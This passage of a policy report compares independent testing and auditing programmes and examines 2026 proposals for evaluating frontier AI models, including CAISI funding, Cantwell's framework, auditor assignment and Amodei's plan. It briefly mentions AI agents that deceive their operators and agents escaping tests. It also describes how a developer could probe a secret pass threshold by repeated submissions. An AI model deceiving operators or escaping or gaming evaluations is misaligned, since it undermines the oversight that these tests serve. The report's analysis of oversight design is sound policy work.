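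The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest factories cut the most. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

The experiment changed four things together, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Randomly assigned auditors would still skip measurements if they were underpaid, and factories could still bribe well-paid auditors if nobody checked their work. They also caution that results from one Indian state may not apply to other countries or industries. Gujarat's regulator took part from the beginning, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*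 says the findings supported clear recommendations for reform.

The clearest parallel to the Gujarat study is in medical devices, where a European manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Government authorities supervise these bodies, and the Gujarat study is not evidence that they misreport, but their incentive is similar. Occasionally repeating their tests unannounced would show whether that incentive affects their results. Audits of carmakers' safety systems under the new UN rules could create the same incentive wherever the manufacturer picks the auditor.

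UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI models, avoid only part of this problem. Developers don't pay them, but a developer that disliked a report could withhold its next model, much as a Gujarati factory could hire a more lenient auditor. Private evaluators hired by developers depend on them for both payment and access to models.

### The five compared

| Programme | Who takes part | What the public sees | Who pays the tester | Measured effect |
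|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Any developer | Scores by developer's name | Government | Best miss rate fell from 4.1% to 0.23%, mostly through new technology |
| US crash ratings | Cars the agency selects | Scores by model | Government | 20–25% lower risk of death in cars with good scores |
| FAA drone sites | Clients who pay | Little about results | Mostly clients, grants and states | Faster testing and approvals; little use of data |
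| FCA sandbox | Firms the regulator accepts | Names of firms | The regulator supervises | 15% more capital raised |
| Gujarat audits | Compulsory for eligible factories | Reports go to the regulator | Central pool | 80% fewer false reports; less pollution |

The two programmes that publish scores by name, NHTSA's and NIST's, are the two in which government pays for the test, and these facts are probably connected. A site that depends on fees, like the American Center for Mobility, has to offer clients secrecy. NHTSA doesn't need carmakers as customers, and developers who submit to NIST accept publication because a good score helps them sell.

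However, publication does not seem to be essential, because private test results can change behaviour if they reach someone with power over the firm. Gujarat's audit reports went to the regulator, and factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. Most of CAISI's findings on American models also stay private, but CAISI cannot order a developer to fix anything. It therefore lacks both the penalties behind Gujarat's audits and the publicity of the crash ratings.

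Open entry matters most when the tester needs a firm's cooperation, as with unreleased models, prototype vehicles and new devices. For those, NIST's offer to test any developer's product is the better approach. Its main drawback is the work of testing many weak products. NIST's limit of one submission per developer every four months is a simple way to reduce that work without choosing among developers.

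## Which rules on access and disclosure have been proposed, and whom would they favour?

The AI testing reforms proposed in 2026 borrow features of the older programmes, such as open entry and testers who aren't paid by the firms they test. By early December no American proposal had become law. Most would put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a start-up would rarely have to pay for a required test. It could still lose out if customers came to expect a test it couldn't get, or if it had to queue behind OpenAI for an understaffed tester.

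### A legal basis and more money for CAISI

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave the centre for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, Roll Call reported, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

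The amount of funding matters to entrants because a tester with little money has to choose whom to evaluate. At $400,000 an evaluation, which is probably an overestimate, $20 million would pay for 50 evaluations a year and $100 million for 250. If they could run only 50, officials would reasonably start with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and might never get to a start-up.

A legal basis would protect CAISI's existence but not necessarily its openness. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the centre's reported removal of documentation about its testing agreements with companies. To prevent such removals, a law would have to list what CAISI must publish.

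In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about AI safety. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted faster work on standards and enough money and expertise for CAISI. They also wanted the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently, and qualified private testers to add to the government's capacity. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, described the letter as a call for mandatory standards and testing. More testers would shorten the wait for testing, which would help small developers most.

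Cantwell had published her own framework a week earlier. Under it, NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) thought government experts should handle tests involving biological and nuclear weapons, while private testers might be better at judging whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide said penalties were still undecided.

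Public disclosure would help buyers and smaller rivals. But continuous testing would be a recurring cost, and the standards would also cover open-source models, whose developers can't control copies that others have modified.

### Who should do the testing?

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed an outside check on the government's judgement under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for advanced models. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for government use.

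These centres would be more independent of developers than of the agencies. The federation regards their existing work with those agencies as an advantage, and in technical terms it is. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on the department for income may hesitate to say that the NSA's threshold is wrong.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then qualify because it runs part of the grid, whether or not it already buys from OpenAI. This proposal favours outsiders most clearly of the current ones. The criteria would be easy to write but harder to apply, because thousands of hospitals and utilities perform essential functions, and giving them all a powerful hacking model would be close to releasing it to the public. Officials would also have to check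 that each organisation could keep the model secure, which large ones could show more easily. A security contractor could run the model for a small utility that could not show this.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditing firms, fund them with fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to audits. Developers now choose their own outside evaluators, so assigning audits would give new auditing firms a way into the market, unless only large firms could meet the accreditation standards. The proposal partly responds to Supreme Court decisions that the federation believes have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but a federal clearinghouse could come under similar political pressure.

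A bipartisan House draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would let developers choose their own auditors. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish risk reports and retain a licensed organisation to audit their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would certify the auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still hire the most lenient licensed one. Gujarat assigned auditors randomly to prevent this.

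### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more far-reaching plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on the most advanced models:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test every such model, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
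3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the access of an employee.
4. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. A qualified agency would hold back models that became too capable without matching safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported an earlier version of his proposal on 10 June. Two days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so he has reason to care about this. A published procedure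 would help small developers even more, since they have fewer contacts in Washington.

Compulsory testing is less useful when the testers are slow. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test. Suppose ten developers submit models in one month and CAISI can test two a month. With a one-month deadline, eight models would be released untested. If there were no deadline, the last developer would wait an extra four months, which a company with one product may not survive.

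A government can also use its contracts, rather than a new law, to make testing hard to avoid. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) recommends awarding federal contracts only to developers that have completed an evaluation and received approval to release. That would work quickly, but developers with existing access agreements would be the first to qualify.

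| Proposal | Who would have to take part | Who would test or audit | Main risk for entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | Nobody, by itself | CAISI | Scarce testing goes to the leaders |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers of models covered by NIST standards | Government and private testers | Recurring costs, especially for open models |
| Federation's research centres | Nobody, since the review is voluntary | Federally funded centres | Longer reviews |
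| Federation's clearinghouse | Companies opt in to the fees | Accredited auditors, assigned to them | Customers may expect an audit from everyone |
| Great American AI Act | Developers above $500 million in revenue | A licensed auditor the developer retains | Customers may expect an audit from everyone |
| Amodei's plan | Developers of the most advanced models | Government or licensed testers | A freeze in the ranking of developers |

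### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially if they sell a single family of models (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument about costs holds if every model needs a test. At $400,000 per test, a company with one model would pay $400,000, while a small firm that had adapted 50 models for 50 clients would pay $20 million.

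Sacks made the same accusation earlier, in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for state AI laws that he said were hurting start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". Sacks isn't a neutral judge either, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capital does better when start-ups face few rules. He thinks safety is up to the developers, and told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

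Other critics have worried less about start-ups than about the leading company protecting its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows development can protect a leader. If every top developer has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, a company four months ahead keeps its lead and can spend less to maintain it. But if the rule starts at a level of ability that only the leader has reached, the second company can cut the lead to one month.

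Chatbot subscribers made a related accusation on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Six days earlier, Amodei (2026) had called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours.

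The subscribers have a plausible grievance, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly harm customers much as a price-fixing cartel does. However, similar public statements by several executives do not prove that they made a deal, and American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule. A limit written by Congress would therefore be legally safer than one the companies arranged themselves. According to Parekh, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits in November without naming a government enforcer, which is closer to what the subscribers object to.

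### Do thresholds answer the charge?

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's June framework supports this. According to Quartz (2026), it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. If Congress adopted thresholds like these, most of the firms Sacks is worried about would be exempt.

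But small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Congress would leave that danger unaddressed if it exempted small developers, but Sacks is right about the costs of covering them. A threshold based on training operations also becomes outdated quickly. If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ today would take 10²⁴ in about two years.

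Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These would cover a small but dangerous model, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it meets the threshold. The most workable law would probably exempt firms below a set revenue, because revenue is easy to check. It could still require tests of those firms' models in only a few dangerous fields, such as protein design, and pay for the tests with public money.

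The voluntary system also protects established firms. ARI (2026) and other groups told senators in September that companies' voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Under such a system, the developers with the most wanted models have the most bargaining power. The think tank Third Way similarly says that a company can walk away from CAISI at any time. Amodei himself argues against self-regulation on the grounds that a single company's defection could endanger the public. The risk of capture under his plan should be compared with the risk under the current system of unpublished rules and invited partners, not with a free market that anyone can enter. In August, a group of senators asked the administration for a public framework set out in law, so that companies and their customers could understand the rules (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*,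 2026).

The capture charge has more force against Amodei's view that any federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that a patchwork of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press. He is probably right wherever the state laws lack size thresholds, because only a large company can hire lawyers for each state. But Amodei also argues that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from being sued. Such protection would mostly benefit companies with big compliance departments, so he is giving up an advantage that a company seeking capture would want.

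### Fees and common pools

Fees that rise with a firm's size make testing affordable for entrants. Suppose each test costs $400,000 and each developer pays 0.02% of its revenue. A company with $6 billion in revenue pays $1.2 million, and two start-ups with $10 million each pay $2,000, which together covers all three tests. If the scheme is optional, the large company can leave and buy its own test for $400,000, and the start-ups' $4,000 then has to cover tests costing $800,000. The federation's clearinghouse faces this problem because its fees are opt-in. Scaled fees therefore have to be compulsory or supplemented with public money, and public money would subsidise some of the world's richest companies unless they paid full price.

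Paying testers from a common pool and assigning them centrally, as in Gujarat, reduces the developer's control. Random assignment could give an unreleased model to an auditor who also works for the developer's main competitor, and few evaluators are qualified to test for dangers such as bioweapons. Administrators would therefore have to exclude conflicts of interest and match specialists to models, and companies might try to influence those decisions.

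Every extra tester also adds to the risk that a model will leak. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten testers would be nearly 10%. Testers could reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch how they test.

### Open application

Letting any developer apply for a test would help firms that officials don't already know. Handling the applications would take staff time, though a small charge would discourage applicants who aren't serious. Published criteria make the choice of applicants fairer but don't increase the number of tests.

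Open application could also weaken security where the pass mark is secret. A developer that learns only whether each version of its model passed could still find the threshold by submitting stronger and weaker versions. Each result can halve the range in which the threshold lies, so ten results can narrow it about a thousandfold. Under NIST's rule for face recognition, which allows one submission every four months, getting ten results would take three years. Such a limit would have to apply to a company and its affiliates together, or a large company could submit through several subsidiaries.

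### Publication after a fixed delay

A fixed publication date would stop officials from choosing which results the public sees. It would have applied equally to CAISI's findings on Chinese and American models. Buyers and small rivals would gain, but a start-up with one product could lose more from a bad result than a company with twenty.

The length of the delay is a trade-off between security and usefulness. If developers replace their best models every six months, results published 90 days after release are useful to buyers for about three months. A shorter delay might expose a weakness before the developer has fixed it. The publisher could report that an unfixed weakness exists but withhold the technical details.

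Companies could leave a voluntary scheme, so it is probably safest to make testing compulsory before publishing results by name. Until then, an institute could publish a log of weaknesses and repairs.

### Separating those who set tests from those who run them

Cantwell's framework would divide the work between NIST, the testers and the auditors, so that each could catch the others' mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use existing research centres would have a similar effect, though the federation concedes that it would add time and expense. It thinks both are manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

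The delay could still matter, since an extra week would add almost a quarter to a 30-day review. Separating testing from standard-setting also slows learning, because testers who discover a new way for an agent to escape would have to persuade another organisation to add it to the standard, whereas UK AISI can change its own tests the next day. A sensible compromise would let testers add experimental tests immediately, but those tests would count towards a pass or fail only after the standard-setter had approved and published them.
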